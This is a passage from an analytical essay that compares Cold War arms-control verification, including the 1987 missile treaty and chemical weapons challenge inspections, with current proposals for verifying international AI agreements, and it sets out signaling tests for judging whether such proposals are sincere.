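The Americans now had to consider Soviet inspections of their own sites. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Trims Verification Plan for Missile Treaty* reported that on 25 August they presented a plan that allowed far fewer inspections and dropped the proposal to station inspectors permanently at missile factories. Weinberger said that the Soviets must not use verification to acquire American technology unconnected with the treaty. Other officials said that the new plan removed provisions Moscow could have used to spy on unrelated Western facilities. The European countries that hosted American missiles had also raised questions about inspections on their soil. American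 companies had reason to worry too, since the Soviet draft would have opened private plants to inspection.

Washington's official explanation was that Gorbachev's acceptance of a total ban in July had made verification simpler. The CIA history shows that American negotiators had told the Soviets in April, well before the retreat, that a total ban would make verification easier, so the explanation was more than an excuse. Under a total ban, inspectors would not need to count the missiles leaving a factory. But the argument explains the loss of the factory inspectors better than it explains the worry about unrelated sites. A country that cheated on a total ban would hide its missiles at undeclared sites, so a right to search such sites would be as useful as before.

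The treaty of December 1987 restored resident inspectors at missile plants, which the August plan had dropped. American inspectors lived outside a plant at Votkinsk, in the Urals, and Soviet inspectors outside one at Magna, Utah. Votkinsk also assembled a permitted long-range missile that resembled the SS-20, so inspectors had to check the missiles leaving the plant. Short-notice inspections were limited to sites that the two governments had listed, and at first to twenty a year, so neither side could inspect an unlisted building it suspected. Even so, an official summary in the Reagan Library (1988) accurately described the provisions as "the most stringent" in the history of arms control to that point.

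There is good evidence that some American officials wanted Moscow to refuse the zero option in 1981. The evidence about inspection "at any time and place" is mostly about what happened after the proposal was made. It shows that Washington took the drawbacks seriously once the Soviets were ready to accept inspectors. Officials had known for decades that inspectors could spy, but they may have given it little thought while Soviet secrecy seemed certain to rule out inspections, and such carelessness can lead to the same proposal as a deliberate trick.

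### Chemical weapons and inspections on demand

The Americans had discussed the drawbacks of their offer in the chemical weapons talks before they made it. On 18 April 1984 Vice President George Bush presented a draft treaty in Geneva that would ban chemical weapons worldwide. Factories that make pesticides or plastics can also make ingredients for poison gas, and a country could store the gas in any warehouse. The draft therefore included challenge inspections, which are short-notice inspections of sites that another party suspects. A government would have 24 hours to open any military site, or any other site it owned or controlled, and would have no right to refuse.

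Soviet diplomats objected that this was one-sided, because the Soviet state owned every factory in the country while most American chemical plants were private. They also called it a licence to spy. Washington amended the article in 1986 to answer the complaint about ownership.

The sharpest objections had come from inside the American government, where the Joint Chiefs and others had warned that the United States could not accept such access itself. The government went ahead despite these warnings.

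On 6 August 1987 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the conference in Geneva that his government would accept compulsory challenge inspections without a right of refusal. Nineteen days later the Americans presented their reduced inspection plan for the missile treaty. They retreated more slowly on chemical weapons, after studying what Soviet inspectors might learn at American laboratories, weapons plants and intelligence sites. President Bush wanted the chemical weapons treaty, and in July 1991 his government formally proposed a weaker procedure that gave the host government more time and much more control over what inspectors saw.

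The Soviet acceptance of inspections also deserves some suspicion. While Soviet diplomats were promising to open every site to inspection, Soviet chemists were secretly developing a new family of nerve agents, later known as Novichok. Moscow may have expected to hide the programme even from challenge inspectors, or the diplomats may not have known about it. Accepting inspection is therefore only weak evidence that a state intends to comply.

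The Chemical Weapons Convention, which governments began signing in January 1993, kept the principle of the 1984 American draft but gave the host up to about five days to admit inspectors, instead of one. Any party can demand an inspection of any place in another party's territory, public or private. The host cannot veto the inspection, and only a three-quarters vote of the treaty organisation's executive council, within 12 hours, can stop it. The host gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors land and may then take up to 108 hours to let them into the site.

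Once inside, the inspectors work under managed access, rules that let the host protect secrets unrelated to the treaty. The host may put away papers, cover equipment and switch off computers. It may restrict chemical analysis to a test for banned substances, so that a sample from a pesticide plant does not reveal how the pesticide is made. In a large complex, the inspectors may have to choose a limited number of buildings at random. If the host holds something back, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the inspectors in another way.

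Suppose Southland suspects that Northland stores nerve gas in a hangar, but Northland is using the hangar to build a secret aircraft. Under the 1984 draft, the inspectors would walk in and see the aircraft. Managed access lets Northland drape a cloth over the aircraft and have the inspectors test the air, the floor and the drains, so they learn little beyond whether there is nerve gas. A dishonest host could use the five days to move the gas, although traces are hard to remove completely and inspectors can watch the exits while they wait.

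This eases the trade-off between verification and security that Coe and Vaynman describe, and a government could have proposed something like it in 1984. The Office of the Secretary of Defense instead backed the version that its colleagues said the country could not accept. The chemical draft is therefore the clearest later case of an offer that its sponsors were not ready to honour in full, though this does not prove that they wrote it to be refused. Some may have believed that only unlimited access would catch a cheat and that the United States could accept the loss of security. American reluctance also continued after the negotiations. In 1998 Congress passed a law that allows the president to refuse an inspection in the United States on national security grounds, an exception that the convention does not contain.

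### How unlikely offers became treaties

If the zero option and the 1984 draft were posturing, defenders of the gamesmanship thesis have to explain why both ended in strong treaties. Their best explanation is that the proposers were trapped, because an offer made to impress the public is hard to withdraw publicly. Admiral Radford had warned in 1956 that the allies would not let Washington back out of a disarmament offer, and by 1987 the European allies had spent six years defending the zero option to their voters. On this view, the officials who wanted a refusal supplied the wording of the treaty and then lost control of it.

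That fits Weinberger and the Pentagon fairly well, but not Reagan, who had resisted the 1982 compromise and never seems to have wanted to abandon the zero option. The officials who hoped for a stalemate needed a president who would present the offer convincingly, and Reagan was convincing partly because he meant it. The division within the government helped to produce a one-sided offer, but it also allowed the government to honour that offer.

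The trap explanation works less well for inspection. In both treaties, Washington publicly backed away from its most sweeping demands and suffered little for it. Moscow and the allies were glad to see the demands shrink because they had secrets of their own to protect. The result was a narrower system that both governments could tolerate at home, which the Americans worked out only after they had to plan for inspectors arriving in their own country.

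The test ban poses another problem for the thesis. Of the three American demands, the inspection quota had the most scientific support, and Washington lowered it the furthest before Moscow had accepted it, yet the complete ban failed. The zero option became a treaty almost unchanged, even though its sponsors had expected Moscow to reject it. How reasonable an offer looked when Washington made it was a poor predictor of whether the two governments would eventually sign it.

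## How to tell a sincere AI verification proposal from a posture

Governments and researchers are now proposing international rules for AI, some of which would need verification. Historians could eventually read the secret papers behind the zero option, but outsiders cannot yet read the equivalent papers for AI proposals. They have to judge a proposer's sincerity by its actions, because the Cold War cases show that the wording of an offer is a poor guide.

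### Cheap talk and costly signals

Any government can say that it wants effective verification, including one that hopes its rival will refuse. Such a statement is cheap talk, meaning that the speaker gives up nothing by making it, whether or not it is true. A costly signal is more informative because a sincere government loses less by sending it than an insincere one does.

In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), the political scientist James Fearon described two ways for leaders to make a signal costly. They can tie their hands with a public promise that would lose them support at home if they broke it, or sink costs by paying up front, for example to mobilise troops. Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* adds costs that fall due over time and costs the sender can later recover. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, has applied all four to AI. A government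 could tie its hands by publicly promising to test its models, or sink costs by building test facilities. Accounting for the use of chips in data centres would be a continuing cost, and a developer might later recover the expense of making its models easier to interpret.

Suppose an observer thinks a proposer is as likely to be sincere as to be posturing, so that 100 of 200 such proposers would be sincere. If 60 of the sincere proposers and 10 of the posturers open a data centre to foreign inspectors, then 60 of the 70 who open one are sincere, or about 86 per cent. Only 40 of the 130 who don't are sincere, or about 31 per cent, so not opening one is evidence of posturing. If all 200 make a speech in favour of inspection, the speech leaves the chance of sincerity at 50 per cent. A more suspicious observer, who starts with a 20 per cent chance of sincerity, would raise it to only 60 per cent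 after seeing a data centre opened.

The example assumes that posturers take the step less often. Andrew Kydd, another political scientist, built a model that explains when they would. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, tested it on 321 people, almost all of them undergraduates, who played a two-round game for money. Each player was either benign or hostile and did not know the partner's type. In the second round, a benign player earned $1 if both cooperated and 67 cents for not cooperating when the partner did. For a hostile player, these two payments were reversed. Both types earned 33 cents if neither cooperated, and nothing if they cooperated and the partner did not. The first round had the same payments, multiplied by a number that made it more or less important than the second.

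Suppose a player thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the partner is benign, and the two rounds are equally important. Winning a benign partner's trust in the first round is worth about 22 cents on average in the second, whichever type the player is. Cooperating in the first round costs a benign player about 11 cents on average, because the partner may not cooperate. It costs a hostile player about 33 cents, because they also give up the chance to exploit the partner. So only a benign player cooperates in the first round. If the first round is less than two-thirds as important as the second, a hostile player also gains by cooperating, to appear benign. If it is more than twice as important, even a benign player will not risk cooperating.

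By this logic, a government that wants to be believed should begin with a step that matters but wouldn't be disastrous if it turned out to be a mistake. Opening one working data centre might qualify. A press release would put too little at risk to be convincing, while opening every military laboratory would be too dangerous.

Players in the experiment behaved roughly as Kydd predicted. Benign players made up fewer than 60 per cent of those who cooperated in the first round when that round was least important and nearly 85 per cent when it was most important, but in the latter case they were much less willing to cooperate. Low initial trust reduced cooperation more than the model predicts. Pairs of benign players who distrusted each other failed to cooperate in the second round 60 to 80 per cent of the time, even when the stakes in the first were moderate. Undergraduates playing for a dollar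 are a weak guide to heads of government, but the result is a reason not to treat a missing signal as proof of bad faith.

### Six things to look for

The Cold War cases suggest six tests. A proposer whose offer might be accepted has to prepare for inspections at home, so it should have worked out what they would involve, as American officials did for the Oak Ridge uranium plant in 1960. It could open some of its own sites before its rival does, and pay for the instruments that inspectors would need. It has reason to talk privately, as Truman's ambassador tried to do in Moscow in 1946, and to say what it would give in return. It should also keep to its terms when the other side moves towards them. A sincere proposal can still fail any of these tests, and an insincere one can pass.

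| What the proposer has done | How a posturer could pass | How a sincere proposer could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Costed inspection of its own sites | A study is cheap, and opponents may order one to find objections | The study is secret, or the talks have only just begun |
| Opened some sites first | It picks sites with nothing to hide, or is already so open that it loses little | Going first would show a stronger rival where it is weak |
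| Funded the tools | The sum is small, or the tools also help its spies | It is waiting for agreement in principle before it spends |
| Offered private talks | It uses them to stall | It needs public pressure to move its rival |
| Named what it would trade | It offers something it no longer wants | Naming a price early would weaken its bargaining position |
| Kept its terms after a concession | The terms favour it so heavily that keeping them is easy | The prospect of real inspectors reveals a danger it had overlooked, or a new government takes office |

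The American estimates for Oak Ridge were secret, so an observer in 1960 would have wrongly concluded that the United States was unprepared. Khrushchev's unilateral troop cuts, by contrast, looked like a bigger sacrifice than they were, because he thought the troops were surplus.

The last test, whether a government keeps its terms after the other side concedes, is the strongest, because a government that is only posturing may have to carry out the terms it keeps. The United States failed this test in 1955, when it shelved its proposed ceilings on armies, and passed it in 1987, when it kept the zero option. But the test can be used only after someone has made a concession, and it can make an honest change of mind look like bad faith, as it might with Washington's narrower inspection plans of 1987.

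Nobody has measured how often real posturers pass these tests. The 60 and 10 in the example are invented, and the answer depends heavily on them. If 30 posturers take the step instead of 10, a pass raises the chance of sincerity to only 67 per cent. Adding up several passes is also risky, because a government that pays for a study to look serious will probably offer private talks for the same reason. Two steps, each with the 60 and 10 of the example, would raise the chance to 97 per cent if they were independent. If the same ten posturers take both steps, the second should leave the observer no surer than the first did.

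AI makes sincerity harder to judge. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) discusses this difficulty in a related setting, namely how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. A sacrifice that looks large today might be trivial to a country that had gained enormous wealth and military power from AI, so an aggressive government could make it and wait. Intentions may also change as new people take office or as power changes those already there. The six tests therefore give evidence only about the current proposer under current conditions. Patell and Guest think reassurance becomes more feasible if the rival is unsure that such an advantage from AI is possible, since it then needs less convincing. They also consider measures that would make the feared act difficult or impossible instead of merely penalizing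 it, though some of these depend on technology that does not exist.

### How far the Baruch Plan is a guide to AI

In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) drew lessons for AI and other powerful technologies from the atomic negotiations of the 1940s. They found that fear of a new technology can turn radical proposals into official policy, as it did when the American government offered to hand its atomic industry to an international authority. But support for such schemes can be "tenuous and cynical". People will back a proposal for different reasons, and it may need the support of hard-headed officials who care mainly about national power. A cynic among the supporters is therefore only weak evidence that the proposal is insincere. Reagan's government, for example, carried out an offer that some of its own officials had hoped Moscow would reject.

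Zaidi and Dafoe also argue that policy came more from short-term aims, domestic politics and poor information than from grand strategy. Scientists had a great deal of influence on the proposals, though opponents could dismiss them as politically naive, and secrecy hampered everyone. A muddled government can therefore fail the same tests as a posturing one, since either may change its terms or fail to prepare for inspectors. An observer who sees a government fail a test should find out whether its departments had ever agreed on the proposal.

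They conclude that failure was "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes. They believe that by the middle of 1946 the American administration had given up whatever hope it had. Truman's private approach to Stalin that November suggests that some hope remained, although he risked little by making it. If they are right that failure was overdetermined, a sincere American offer would have failed too, so the collapse of a negotiation is weak evidence of whether the proposer meant it.

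Zaidi and Dafoe list many objections to their own analogy between atomic technology and AI. Governments owned atomic technology in the 1940s, whereas private companies lead AI development and already sell it around the world. Everyone had seen the bomb destroy two cities, but the risk of an AI accident is harder to see. Atomic materials were easier to control without disrupting industry. More bombs add little once a country can retaliate after any nuclear attack, but there is no obvious point at which more capable AI stops being useful. Other differences favour agreement today, as Zaidi and Dafoe judged that the great powers now know more about each other and that their interests conflict less completely than in 1946. They also caution that they had only one case to learn from, and much less research on the Soviet side of it. RAND has compared AI with the internet, encryption and genetic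 engineering as well as with nuclear technology, so its analysis depends less on a single history.

These objections weaken the lessons about what to inspect more than the lessons about sincerity. A government that wants its proposal refused has no more reason to prepare for AI inspectors than it had to prepare for atomic ones. Private ownership complicates the tests, because a sincere government may be unable to open data centres it does not own. And if AI keeps bringing new advantages, the leading country may prefer a race even to a limit it could verify perfectly, a situation game theorists call Deadlock.

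*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, published by a research group at Oxford, raises a more pessimistic objection. It finds no clear example of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. The great powers could give up intermediate-range missiles because they had other ways to deliver a warhead, but they may have no substitute for advanced AI.

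### Which AI inspections are feasible, and what they expose

An inspection demand is more suspicious if nobody could carry out the inspections, or if the proposer could not tolerate them at home. Judging an AI proposal therefore requires knowing something about what inspectors could do.

Most verification plans start with chips. Companies train advanced AI models on thousands of expensive, specialised chips, usually in large data centres that use a great deal of electricity, and inspectors can count both the chips and the data centres. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) borrows a distinction from nuclear inspection between checking that a declaration is correct and checking that it is complete. A list of data centres is correct if those on it are doing what their owner claims, and complete if there are no others. McCloy and Khrushchev argued about completeness in 1961, when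 McCloy wanted to know how many bombers a country had kept.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates visits to data centres, chip factories and stores as possible now, but these visits require many staff and don't provide continuous monitoring. It also describes a much stricter standard, with short-notice visits, destructive tests on samples of hardware and constant monitoring for deception. It cites other researchers who consider this standard "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". A government that made it a condition of any agreement today would be asking for something it could not supply itself. The demand could be careless, but it would deserve the same suspicion as the American chemical weapons draft of 1984.

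Checking what AI chips are doing exposes much more than counting them, because the same hardware can be used to serve customers, train a new model or plan a military operation. An inspector with full access might learn how a company builds its models or copy the models themselves. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) applies Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between transparency and security to this problem. Arms control works best when a weapon is easy to distinguish from civilian technology and separate from a country's other secrets. AI meets neither condition, so the paper predicts that arms control for AI in general will fail.

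New tools could ease the trade-off. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device for the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. The device records a hash of the data passing through, a short fingerprint that would change if anyone altered the data. The owner keeps the data, and an auditor can later pick a period and require the owner to send the data from that period to a secure facility. The facility checks that the data matches the fingerprint and that the work complied with the agreement, while keeping the contents confidential. The design also blocks subtler ways of smuggling information out, such as varying the timing of messages, and does not rely on a processor that both sides would have to trust.

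A device on a declared data centre's cables would do for the data centre what managed access does for a chemical plant. But it would check only whether the declaration is correct. A hidden data centre would have no such device, so inspectors would still have to find it by other means.

Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. Because the price is so low, funding the device is only weak evidence that a government is sincere, while refusing to fund it is fairly strong evidence of posturing. Suppose 90 of 100 sincere governments would fund the device, compared with 50 of 100 posturing ones. If a government is initially as likely to be sincere as not, funding the device raises the probability that it is sincere to 64 per cent, and refusing lowers it to 17 per cent.

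Another idea is to build chips that can run finished models but cannot efficiently train new ones. A country could fill a data centre with them to show that it was not training anything there. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), owners could probably convert some existing chips of this type back to training easily, so designers would have to make future ones deliberately bad at training.

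Rules about how dangerous a model is would be harder to verify than rules about chips. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) compares the problem with verifying the 1987 missile treaty. Experts built a detector that distinguished the banned SS-20 from its permitted lookalike, the SS-25, by the neutrons from their warheads. Researchers have no comparable instrument that can show, to everyone's satisfaction, that an AI system will do no harm.

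Restrictions on AI research are even harder to verify. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that this research needs relatively few chips and leaves little other physical trace. It recommends measures including protected channels for whistleblowers and international inspection bodies. Interviewing scientists and reading their papers would reveal many secrets and might still miss a small team. A demand for this kind of access looks like a good candidate for a joker, a condition included so that the other side will refuse.

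But there is an honest reason to ask for a limit on AI research. As algorithms improve, developers can get the same abilities from less computing power, so a fixed limit on the size of training runs gradually stops working. Without some limit on research, a treaty on chips would have to keep lowering its thresholds until it covered ordinary computers. The demand is therefore unlike Baruch's veto clause, which Nogee thought the American plan could do without.

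### Applying the tests in late 2026

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a full draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that believes superintelligent AI could cause human extinction. It proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and monitor those above 10²². The ban would cover runs as large as the one behind the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations.

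Under the draft, nobody could keep more than 16 high-end chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. At a realistic speed, a training run on 16 chips would take about two weeks to reach the monitoring threshold and roughly four years to reach the banned level, so large secret runs would be very slow. Inspectors would at first have continuing physical access to the chips in monitored facilities. The draft also provides for challenge inspections and restricts some research.

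Scher and colleagues openly list the drawbacks of their proposed treaty, including that it would give up the American lead and could leak sensitive information. They accept that no government will adopt it soon but show no sign of welcoming a refusal, and they include a staged version that would build up to the full treaty. The tests of sincerity can add little here, because the institute has no large data centres to open and would not bear most of the drawbacks it names. They would become useful if a government adopted the text. A president could propose the treaty sincerely, or because a ban on superintelligence was popular and the rival would never let inspectors live beside its chips. If the president were willing to admit inspectors to an American data centre first, that would be some evidence of sincerity.

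Talks between the United States and China are at a much earlier stage. The two countries discussed AI safeguards in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing (Stan, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, 2026). In September, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Washington on a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical announcements from the two governments, except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later said the two sides also expected to exchange methods for pre-release testing of advanced models (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

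The American side passes the test of private talks, since it was reportedly discussing safeguards with China while Trump rejected them in public (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). A government that wanted credit for seeking peace would endorse safeguards in public and avoid discussing them in private. The talks therefore suggest some real interest, though perhaps only among the officials who attended. Xi called publicly for AI to stay under human control during the same visit, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). His statement is weak evidence that he was sincere, because a Chinese leader could make it whether or not he would accept limits.

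Neither government has had to pass the harder tests, because neither has asked the other for much. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the US-China dialogue involves no commitment to slow development. A week after Bessent's speech, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* reported that public statements did not explain who would staff the alert channel or what would follow an alert. Naming the staff would be a small sign of seriousness, and using the channel to report a serious accident would be a larger one, because the reporting government would be admitting a weakness to its main rival.

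In November, Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). A week later, Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reported that neither side had explained how this would work. Verifying it might require inspectors to watch how commanders use their most secret systems. The wording would also allow a human to approve every recommendation within a second. The promise may still be sincere, because both leaders have a strong interest in keeping control of their own weapons, with or without an agreement.

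China's other initiative is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which it proposed in 2025. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish it in Shanghai. *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, says the organisation aims to promote cooperation and ensure that AI is beneficial, safe and fair, but mentions no inspectors. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) adds that Xi promised 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years, mainly for developing countries.

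That expense suggests that China wants the organisation to succeed, but it does not show that China would accept verification. The training places are aimed at many of the countries whose opinion the superpowers competed for in the 1950s, and they would help win those countries over even if China never admitted an inspector. A better test would be whether China invites the organisation to examine a Chinese data centre. The United Nations' own scientific panel and dialogue on AI, which the General Assembly created in August 2025, assess and discuss the technology but have no power to inspect it.

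The American offer most directly concerned with verification came in September 2025, when Trump told the UN General Assembly that his government would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with an AI verification system that everyone could trust. The convention plainly needs verification, since it has 189 parties and no independent body to inspect them, as Prior (2026) points out in *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*.

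The offer does poorly on funding and preparation. *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise* (2026) reports that the White House had up to 30 people working on biological security at the end of President Biden's term, and that cuts early in Trump's second term depleted this expertise. By August 2026 the White House was trying to strengthen its defences again. A month later, *Trump-Xi Summit*, published by NTI, a group that works to reduce nuclear and biological threats, still described a "leadership vacuum" on AI and bioweapons.

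This evidence does not show that Trump wanted other countries to refuse. His offer had no terms for them to reject, and staff elsewhere in the government could be working on the system in secret. The system may also be harder to build than the speech implied. Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, calls proposals for an international agreement on AI and bioweapons "disconnected from reality". So far, the offer is best treated as a statement that commits Trump to nothing. Detailed terms, a budget or an invitation to test the system at an American laboratory would justify taking it more seriously.

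Companies should face the same tests. The head of an AI company might offer to slow down if its rivals do. A sincere company has good reason to attach that condition, because slowing down alone might only change who leads. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. But a company that expects its rivals to keep racing can make the same offer without expecting to have to slow down, and gain a reputation for caution, so the offer alone should not count as evidence of sincerity.

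A company has less excuse than a government for failing some of the tests. It controls its own buildings, so it could let outside inspectors count the chips in one data centre this year without waiting for a treaty. It could pay for a device like the one Cankaya and colleagues propose, or specify which training runs it would cancel and what proof it would need from others. Private talks are a less reliable test for companies because competition law may discourage rivals from agreeing to hold back products, so a sincere company might ask the government to arrange the talks.

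The acceptance test for a company's offer to slow down would come when a rival agreed to do the same. If the company then demanded that a third competitor join, it might be posturing, or it might honestly fear that competitor. Its earlier statements could help to settle which, provided it had named the necessary participants in advance. There is too little public evidence to say which companies would honour such an offer, and that may not change, because companies, unlike the State Department, may never have to publish the minutes of their meetings.
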